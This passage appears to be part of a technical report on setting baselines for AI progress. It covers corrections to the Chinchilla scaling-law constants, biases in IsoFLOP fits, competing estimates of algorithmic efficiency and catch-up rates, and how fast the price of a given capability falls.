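| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

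Rounding was one of two reasons the published constants fitted the recovered data badly. The paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. D is so large that even this small difference inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Restoring the missing digits closed most of the gap in fit.

The other reason was that the curve-fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants. Such a program adjusts the constants step by step until further steps hardly reduce the total error. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over all runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

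The published confidence intervals were already a sign of a problem. For the exponent a, the third method's interval ran from 0.454 to 0.455, while the second method's ran from 0.462 to 0.534. The two did not overlap, and the third method's was about 70 times narrower. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 0.05 wide from 240 runs, which is 50 times wider than the published one. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so they calculated that matching the published interval would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. The original team had probably done fewer than 500.

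The early stop also explains the narrow interval. Researchers can estimate uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data and seeing how much the constants vary. If the program stops almost as soon as it starts, every refit ends near the same starting point, so the constants barely vary and appear very certain.

The new constants give a = 0.51, which agrees with the first two methods. They also put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The old constants implied a ratio of about 70, which was inconsistent with Chinchilla's design.

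### The two sets of constants as baselines

The table below applies both sets of unrounded constants to three runs, each with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters and tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss, 2022 constants | Predicted loss, 2024 constants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.531 | 2.530 | under 0.001 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
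| 700 billion and 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.806 | 1.886 | 0.080 |

The first run is typical of the small models used for the fit, where the two sets agree almost perfectly. They diverge only when extrapolated to larger models. The third run uses about as much compute as Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5.

The gap is easier to judge as a multiple of compute. Suppose a model of Chinchilla's size reaches a loss of 1.921, as the 2022 constants predict. Under the 2024 constants, that loss should take about ten times Chinchilla's compute, so an observer using them would report a tenfold gain in efficiency. If the model instead reaches 1.974, as the 2024 constants predict, an observer using the 2022 constants would conclude that a quarter of the compute should have been enough. The multiples differ because the 2024 curve is closer to its floor, where each further reduction in loss takes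 more compute.

For the largest run, the 2022 constants predict a loss of 1.806, which is below the 2024 value of E, so under the 2024 constants no amount of compute could reach it. The 2022 constants also predict that three times Chinchilla's compute is enough for a loss of 1.886. A run that reached that loss with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would therefore seem to have wasted 97% of it.

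Suppose an alarm sounds when the observed loss differs from the prediction by more than 0.03, the standard error of E. A negative residual means the model did better than expected.

| Parameters | Observed loss | Residual, 2022 constants | Residual, 2024 constants | Which baseline raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.92 | −0.001 | −0.054 | 2024 only: better than expected |
| 70 billion | 1.95 | +0.029 | −0.024 | Neither |
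| 70 billion | 1.98 | +0.059 | +0.006 | 2022 only: worse than expected |
| 700 billion | 1.81 | +0.004 | −0.076 | 2024 only: better than expected |
| 700 billion | 1.85 | +0.044 | −0.036 | Both, in opposite directions |
| 700 billion | 1.89 | +0.084 | +0.004 | 2022 only: worse than expected |

If the 2024 constants are right, an alarm that still uses the 2022 ones will keep falsely reporting that pretraining has stopped working.

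The old constants can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a new method makes the 700-billion-parameter run four times as efficient. Under the 2024 constants, its loss falls from 1.886 to 1.871, a residual of −0.015. Under the 2022 constants, the residual is +0.065, so the observer would report that the model did worse than predicted. The correct 2024 constants give the right sign, but the change is still too small to trigger the alarm, because even large efficiency gains barely lower the loss when it is near the floor.

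### How certain the corrected constants are

The 2024 constants fit the recovered data better, but other reasonable fitting choices give noticeably different predictions. Besiroglu and colleagues also published a fit that keeps the five runs they had dropped. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) refitted 217 runs from the Chinchilla dataset and changed only the measure of error. One version minimises squared error, and the other minimises the Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight.

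| Fit | E | Predicted loss, 70 billion parameters | Predicted loss, 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 1.937 | 1.814 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 1.921 | 1.806 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.817 | 1.974 | 1.886 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 2.01 | 1.94 |
| Czech and colleagues, Huber loss | 1.827 | 1.981 | 1.895 |
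| Czech and colleagues, squared error | 1.905 | 2.023 | 1.954 |

The last four fits avoid the early stop, but their predictions for Chinchilla's loss still span 0.05, about as much as the gap between the 2022 and 2024 constants. Five of the 245 runs account for a shift of 0.04. On the 2024 curve, lowering Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.05 takes roughly eight times as much compute. An observer with no reason to prefer one of these fits therefore could not call an efficiency gain smaller than that a divergence.

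A developer can do better than this by fitting a law to its own runs, with exact losses and at larger scale. Porian and colleagues tested their law by training a 901-million-parameter model with more compute than any run in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. They found that the loss followed a predictable curve only after they had tuned the training settings for each model size. In their other experiments, the same kind of curve extrapolated poorly. This suggests that when a law fails to predict the next-largest run, the cause can be poor tuning of the smaller runs.

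### Why compute alone is not enough

A baseline that predicts loss from compute alone assumes that every developer uses the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

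A model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens would use the same training compute as Chinchilla. If the formula holds at such a high ratio of tokens to parameters, the 2024 constants predict a loss of 2.031. A baseline that used only compute would predict 1.974, so the model would appear to do worse than expected by 0.057, even though the relationship between size, data and loss had not changed.

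The reverse happened when developers adopted the Chinchilla ratio. Under the 2024 constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.000, and a model with 20 tokens per parameter could match it with about half the compute. Someone tracking loss against compute would have seen a sudden improvement in 2022. The improvement was real, but it came from splitting compute better between parameters and training tokens, and the formula would have predicted it if N and D were entered separately.

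### Bias in IsoFLOP parabolas

Many developers use Hoffmann and colleagues' second method because it avoids fitting all five constants at once. They train models of several sizes with the same compute budget, plot loss against the logarithm of model size, and fit a parabola to this "IsoFLOP" curve. The bottom of the parabola marks the best size for that budget. Plotting the best sizes against several budgets on logarithmic axes and fitting a line gives the exponent for how the best size grows with compute.

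Czech and colleagues showed that this method can give wrong answers even on perfect data. They generated losses from known formulas, without any noise, and found three sources of error:

- The true curve is not a parabola. Unless α and β are equal, one side is steeper than the other, which pulls the bottom of the fitted parabola away from the true minimum. The wider the range of model sizes, the larger the error. With the rounded Chinchilla constants, the predicted number of tokens at 10²⁴ FLOP was 0.3% too low for a narrow range and 5.1% too low for a very wide one.
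- Researchers have to guess where the minimum lies before they choose which sizes to train. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the exponent comes out right but every predicted size is wrong by a constant factor.
- If the guess gets worse as the budget grows, the exponent itself is wrong, and the error increases with extrapolation.

The biases can also matter in practice. Czech and colleagues recovered the IsoFLOP data for Meta's Llama 3 from a published figure and compared the parabola method with a direct fit of the formula. At the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method's estimate of the best number of tokens was about 60% higher than the direct fit's. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. After they filtered out off-centre points and budgets without a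 clear minimum, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

An error of this kind would hardly affect an alarm based on loss. The curve is almost flat near the minimum, so a large mistake in the number of tokens raises loss only slightly. On the 2024 Chinchilla curve at the same scale, a 6.5% change in compute changes loss by about 0.001. The bias matters much more for tracking model sizes or tokens per parameter, since a 60% error in the baseline could look like an industry-wide change of strategy.

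Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the full formula instead. For any given α and β, ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B, so a program has to search over only α and β. In tests on noisy artificial data with off-centre sampling, the worst error in the exponent a was 34% with this approach and 716% with parabolas. Czech and colleagues assume in these tests that the formula is correct. They cite *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) in support of it, but acknowledge that other forms exist.

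### A checklist for accepting a scaling law

Many published scaling laws come with too little information for readers to check them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a quantified law. Only 28 described how they had fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or model checkpoints used in the fit. Anyone building a baseline from a published law should first check the following points.

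1. Residuals should centre on zero at every scale. Plot them against compute, model size and tokens per parameter, because an average of zero can hide small models that lie above the curve and large ones that lie below it. Use the constants with all their digits, and recompute a few of the original losses to make sure that nobody has rounded them.

2. The extrapolation should be no longer than one that has already worked. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a law stays accurate, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. Chinchilla used about 190 times the largest budget in the IsoFLOP experiments, and a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would use 20,000 times that budget. The best evidence is a large run that the researchers left out of the fit and then predicted.

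3. The text and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) should match. A tokenizer that packs 10% more text into each token raises the loss per token by about 10% for an equally good model. At Chinchilla's size that is 0.2, several times the gaps discussed above. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives about 1.71 for Chinchilla's compute, but they used other text and another tokenizer, so the difference from 1.97 is not a residual. Measuring loss per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer but not of the text. Chinchilla's loss ranges from 0.34 bits per byte on computer code to 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems.

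4. The new run should use the same definitions of parameters and compute as the fit. Fifteen of the papers in the survey did not explain how they had counted them. The researchers should also have tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up for small models as well as large ones.

5. The paper should name the program that fitted the curve, the measure of error it minimised and the starting values it tried. Restart the fit from several different points. If the constants change, or hardly move from where they started, the program has not found the best fit.

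6. The intervals should be plausible for the number of runs, and they should cover the predicted loss as well as the exponents. The errors in the five constants are linked, so a builder cannot simply add them up. Refit the formula to a few thousand resamples of the data, predict the new run's loss each time, and use the spread of those predictions as the baseline's uncertainty.

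## Estimating algorithmic efficiency and choosing the rate to expect

A scaling law reflects the training methods used for the models it was fitted to, so a baseline that spans several years also needs an estimate of how fast those methods improve. Published estimates range from a 1.6-fold to a 60-fold reduction in required compute each year, partly because the data are limited and partly because the studies measure different things.

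### Fitting the rate or rerunning old methods

Researchers can estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from published models. They collect each model's release date, training compute and performance, then work out how much less compute newer models need for the same result. This method covers many models with little effort. But the models also differ in size, data and tuning, and the fit has to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of release date.

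The alternative is to rerun old and new methods under the same conditions. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. This means efficiency doubled every 16 months.

Rerunning old methods costs money, so the reruns are usually small. The estimated efficiency gain also depends on the performance target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, which makes the new method look only slightly better. But it may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or never reach it, and then better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

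### The earlier standard of 3× a year

For language models, the usual reference has been *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, starting from the Chinchilla formula and letting the effective size of the model and its data grow with time:

L = E + A/(N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A model published one year later performs as if it had e^g times as many parameters and e^h times as much data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^(g + h) a year. Ho and colleagues found that efficiency doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.83× a year, which people usually round to 3×.

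Later work often quotes the total gain, 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which doesn't quite match the annual rate of 2.83×. At that rate, the gain would take about nine and a half years, and spread over eleven years it is only 2.5× a year. A builder who copies one figure and checks it against the other will find a small discrepancy that doesn't reflect any change in AI.

The fit also falsely assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low. In a review for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho called the criticism potentially devastating, since true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

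### Ablations recover less than tenfold

If methods improved 22,000-fold, rerunning the old ones should show where the gain came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried this with ablations, which swap one component for an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Their model was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and had 3.6 million parameters.

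| Newer component | Older component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

The compute reductions from different improvements overlap. Removing four improvements at once should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55 if their effects multiplied, but the measured increase was a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times less. Multiplying gains from separate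 papers will therefore give an expected rate that is too high.

The experiments left out mixture-of-experts designs (about 2× in the literature), better datasets (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×). Including all three brings the total to about 76×, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by asking whether a new method's advantage depends on how much compute it gets. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each:

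LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Loss above the irreducible 1.9 falls with training compute C as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. To match the loss of a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs a multiple of C that grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in C therefore more than doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to come within 3.4 of the irreducible loss and 29 times as much to come within 2.5. A Transformer with older components had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so replacing those components reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale.

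The other gain that grows with scale comes from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. Following that law wasted little compute in small training runs but more as compute budgets grew.

At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the extrapolated gains are as follows.

| Source of gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's law | 352× |
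| From Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Changes with a constant benefit, including mixture of experts | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. The annual rate is 2.1×, and the total still differs from Ho and colleagues' figure by a factor of 6.5.

The 3.7× figure for Chinchilla uses the rounded 2022 constants, whose errors were discovered in 2024. The corrected constants give about 2.4×, which would cut the total to roughly 2,100×, or 2.0× a year.

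Uncertainty about the LSTM curve matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year over eleven years. Their central estimate was 6,930× in an abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, about twice the revised figure.

In a review for Epoch AI, Ho finds the idea of scale-dependent gains convincing but doubts the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the paper projects gains at budgets several orders of magnitude larger. The largest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters, and the paper left out later versions of the design.

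### The reference point sets the rate

If a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the compute scale used as the reference. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows how much this choice matters, using projections that appear to come from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper.

| Compute at which methods are compared | Gain, 2017–2025 | Annual rate | Doubling time |
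|---|---|---|---|
| Rising each year with actual training budgets | 21,400× | 3.5× | about 7 months |
| Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | 1.9× | about 13 months |

The first row nearly matches the earlier 8-month doubling time. The second is an estimate of the gain from better methods if budgets had stayed fixed, and most of that gain comes from the Transformer. Forethought puts the Transformer's advantage at 28× at only 10¹⁷ FLOP, so everything else contributed at most a factor of 5.5 over eight years, or 1.24× a year.

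The reference method matters as much. In a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers.

This is a problem for a baseline built on effective compute, which treats growth in compute and growth in efficiency as separate inputs. The 63% figure assumes that training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. The same unchanged design would appear to improve 2.2-fold a year if budgets grew tenfold, and 1.3-fold if they doubled. An alarm set to expect 1.63-fold growth could signal a research breakthrough in the first case and a research slowdown in the second, when developers had only changed their spending. Using a recent method as the reference and comparing methods at a stated amount of compute would fix this.

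### Mixture of experts and better data

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant 2× efficiency gain. Forethought cites two scaling studies that found much larger gains. One found 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both studies the gain grew with compute.

Replacing 2× with 7× raises the total to about 11,800×, or 2.3× a year, and closes most of the gap with Ho and colleagues' estimate. The objection changes the size of the estimate but supports its main claim, since the share of progress that depends on scale would rise from 88% to 97%. However, the two studies disagree widely, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the better recipes for scaling these models came after 2023.

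Data is a harder problem for the claim, because the ablations trained every model on the same collection of web text and so could not detect any benefit from better text. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better text explains most of what people credit to algorithms, although he sees signs that changes in method have begun to contribute more.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) compared the effects of better data and better training recipes. Patel and Han chose a public recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

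Multiplying the separate gains gives 44×, but the newest recipe on the newest data improved on the oldest pair by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. As in the ablations, combining the separate gains overstates the joint gain. Patel and Han also found that recipe and data contributed almost independently to benchmark scores, which is hard to reconcile with so large a shortfall. Benchmark noise and the extrapolation of some curves may explain part of the shortfall.

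Patel and Han's 12× cannot simply be used to fill the 6.5× gap left by Gundlach and colleagues, because it is based on benchmark scores. Text chosen to help with exam questions can raise those scores without lowering a model's loss on ordinary text. Better data may also matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text. Gains from data would then shrink with scale while gains from architecture grew, so a rate measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP could be too high or too low for a run a million times larger.

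Neither study covers reinforcement learning. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his review even though training compute did not grow much. Scale-dependent gains cannot explain this improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Faster rates from recent models

Fits to recent models give higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the saving at about 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. Ho and his co-authors assumed that each model's capability follows

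capability = k × log(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k, the benefit of extra compute, from 12 models in Meta's Llama families, then calculated b for every model and tracked how it rose.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Suppose, hypothetically, that b rises by 0.4 units a year. If tenfold compute adds 0.5 units, the year's progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.8, or about 6.3. If tenfold compute adds only 0.25 units, the same progress is equivalent to multiplying it by 10^1.6, or about 40. Halving k squares the estimated rate, so a modest error in the slope fitted to a few Llama models can move the estimate across most of the published range.

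In his review, Ho guesses that progress is about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He also gives a reason to doubt such high rates. At 10× a year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though their designs are not that different.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The paper estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. This differs from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models at a given compute budget.

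Catching up can be much faster because later developers know that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the leading model's answers. Training a small model to imitate a larger one is called distillation. Ho's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Judged alone, DistilBERT shows a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute. Distillation reduced only the compute needed to repeat the result once the teacher existed.

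MIRI uses several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, it finds the models that successively set a record for reaching that score with the least training compute. A line through those records gives the factor by which the required compute falls each year. The median across score levels is 16×, and a weighted average is 57×, rounded to 60× in the post's title.

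The higher figure, the weighted average of 57×, depends heavily on the 45-point level, where the fitted saving is about 30,000× a year. Without that level, the average falls to 25×. The fitted line there starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute. The gap reflects Grok 3's heavy use of compute, not a tenfold improvement in training methods within a week. The median is less sensitive to individual models. Removing both Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which a critic had blamed for the result, left it at 16×.

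Other features of the method push the estimate up. It picks the model with the least training compute at each capability level, so a compute estimate that is too low can set the record. It also counts only pretraining compute while scoring reasoning models at their highest effort. In the post's own check, Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of a model released 7.5 months earlier and beat it, which implies a rate of 40× a year. But the newer model wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, and the two were close in ability before post-training.

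MIRI expects algorithmic efficiency to improve 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Both MIRI and the critic forecast the least compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 29 September 2026. MIRI's forecast implied a 20-fold saving and the critic's a 13-fold saving, so they were closer than the argument suggested. No one appears to have published a check of either forecast.

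### The same result for a tenth of the compute

Suppose one team reaches a benchmark score, and a year later another team reaches it with one tenth of the training compute. For illustration, we can call the second result fast if that team used less than half the expected compute, slow if it used more than twice the expected compute, and normal otherwise.

| Baseline | Expected saving in a year | Expected compute, as a share of the original | Verdict on 10% |
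|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | 64% | Fast |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | 2.1× | 48% | Fast |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.83× | 35% | Fast |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 17% | Normal |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 6% | Normal |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.7% | Slow |

The second team was matching a known result, so the catch-up rates apply, and an alarm based on 3× a year would probably be false. The result could still be unusual if the second team used no outputs from the first model and its recipe keeps a tenfold advantage when both recipes run side by side at several scales. In that case, the methods have improved and the slower rates are the right comparison.

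The width of the intervals weakens all of these conclusions. *A Rosetta Stone* gives a range from no saving to 50×, and MIRI's forecast gives 2× to 200×. A tenfold saving falls within both ranges, so it is not a divergence from either.

### Was DeepSeek-V3 a break in the trend?

By late January 2025, many people saw DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, as a break in the trend, because a Chinese developer had come close to the leading American models with much less compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead described it as an expected point on a falling cost curve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes the rate of improvement he had in mind, which he guessed was about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× his team had estimated in 2020.

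We can test this against GPT-4, which came out 1.8 years before DeepSeek-V3 and took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch's estimate, about six times as much. If the two models were equally capable, the compute needed for that level of ability fell sixfold. DeepSeek-V3 did better on most benchmarks, so the reduction was probably larger. If matching it with GPT-4's methods would have taken three times GPT-4's compute, the reduction was eighteenfold. The threefold figure is an assumption, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the difference in ability.

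| Annual rate | Expected saving over 1.8 years | Verdict if the saving was 6× | Verdict if the saving was 18× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 3.8× | Normal | Fast |
| 2.83× | 6.4× | Normal | Fast |
| 4× (Amodei) | 12× | Normal | Normal |
| 6× | 25× | Slow | Normal |
| 16× | 140× | Slow | Slow |

At Amodei's rate, DeepSeek-V3 is on trend in both cases. It would count as fast only if its abilities were worth more than about four times GPT-4's compute. At the older standard of 2.83×, whether it counts as fast depends on how much better than GPT-4 it was.

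But Amodei's 4× may be too high for this test. In the quoted passage, he counts techniques for running models more efficiently on their hardware and says that new hardware has the same effect, though neither necessarily reduces the number of operations. According to the forum post, such a rate partly double-counts growth in computing power. The post's example is nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2 seven years later for about one six-hundredth of the cost, a total improvement of 2.5× a year. By the post's rough breakdown, better methods and data account for a factor of 40, or 1.7× a year. Against that 1.7× baseline, DeepSeek-V3's efficiency gain looks fast even if the model only equalled GPT-4.

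MIRI's catch-up rates lead to the opposite conclusion, that DeepSeek-V3's efficiency gain was slower than expected, but they are a poor match for this case. They track the model that reached each level with the least training compute, whereas DeepSeek built V3 to compete with the best models of late 2024. Comparing V3 with one of those models would be fairer, but their developers have not published the training compute.

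## Estimating how fast the cost of a capability falls

AI developers publish their prices, so outsiders can maintain a price baseline more easily than one built on training compute. Yet published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 1.7× to 200× a year, and one price series is rising. Much of the spread comes from researchers measuring the price of different things.

### Three prices that move differently

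AI companies charge by the token, with separate rates for input (text the model reads) and output (text it writes). Researchers turn these rates into three kinds of series:

- The token price at a fixed score is what a million tokens cost from the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score.
- The task price at a fixed score also counts how many tokens the model uses on each task.
- The cost of running the best model is the task price of whichever model holds the record at the time, so the score rises along the series.

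An invented year shows how far apart they can move.

| Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | 60% | $10 | 10,000 | $0.10 |
| This year's cheapest at 60% | 60% | $1 | 40,000 | $0.04 |
| This year's best | 80% | $10 | 100,000 | $1.00 |

At a fixed score, the price per token fell tenfold and the price per task fell 2.5-fold, while the cost of running the best model rose tenfold.

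Real models show the same effect. The Brooks Review's blog post *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) uses data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 costs half as much per output token ($15 per million against $30), but it writes about 48,000 tokens per task against 26,000, so its output costs only slightly less per task ($0.72 against $0.78). The cost per task can also rise despite a price cut. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Anthropic cut one of its charges by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1, yet the model cost $3.69 per benchmark task, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, because it wrote more.

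Task prices can also leave out costs. The blog's figures count only output, which is misleading for agents, models that work through many steps and reread the same material at each one. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of coding tasks at Kimi K3's list prices, with the model set to low effort. Output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 54% of the cost, so an output-only price would have missed almost half the bill. Cached input, which the provider has already processed and sells at a discount, made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost. Few series count failed attempts either. If an attempt costs $0.50 and succeeds half the time, a completed task costs $1 on average.

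### Epoch's token prices

The fastest estimates come from a 2025 Epoch AI study of token prices. Epoch used the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks as milestones. For each milestone, it listed each model that became the cheapest to reach that score, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices. Prices fell by a median of 50× a year, or 200× when only data since January 2024 were included. The rate for individual milestones ranged from 9× to 900× a year.

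GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, became 40× cheaper a year. The prices behind that figure fell in steps.

| Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
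| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price fell twelvefold in one week of 2024, then hardly changed from May to December. A steady decline of 40× a year would have cut it ninefold over those months. An alarm that checked this series every few months would have signaled a collapse in prices and then a stall, though both are part of the trend Epoch fitted. Models also improved during the stall, from Gemini 1.5 Flash's 39% to Phi 4's 53%, but the series doesn't reflect how far a model exceeds GPT-4's 33%.

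The 900× figure, for GPT-4o's score on the same test, has much weaker support because it rests on four models released within seven months. Refitting the line without the last of them, Phi 4, lowers the rate to about 30× a year. Epoch cautioned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last. That caution also applies to the 200× median, which leaves out the older data.

Token prices also miss the growth in answer length.

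### Prices per question

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, took the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied its prices by the number of tokens the model had used on the benchmark. They then fitted

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

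where logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main fits exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Annual fall, all models (90% interval) | Annual fall, open-weight models (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) |
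| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of 5× to 10× a year. The software estimate uses only 13 price observations, and its interval includes a rise in price. They give two reasons, besides counting tokens, for finding a slower fall than Epoch did. Their data start later, so they miss any unusually fast early declines, and they cover nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Some of their other choices make the estimated fall faster, such as leaving out price rises that occurred when cheap providers stopped offering old models.

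Epoch has since switched to prices per question too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks falls 47% a quarter, which compounds to 13× a year. The price falls faster for mathematics (16× to 19× a year) than for games such as chess (7× to 10×). The overall rate of 13× is much closer to Gundlach's estimate than to Epoch's earlier median of 50×.

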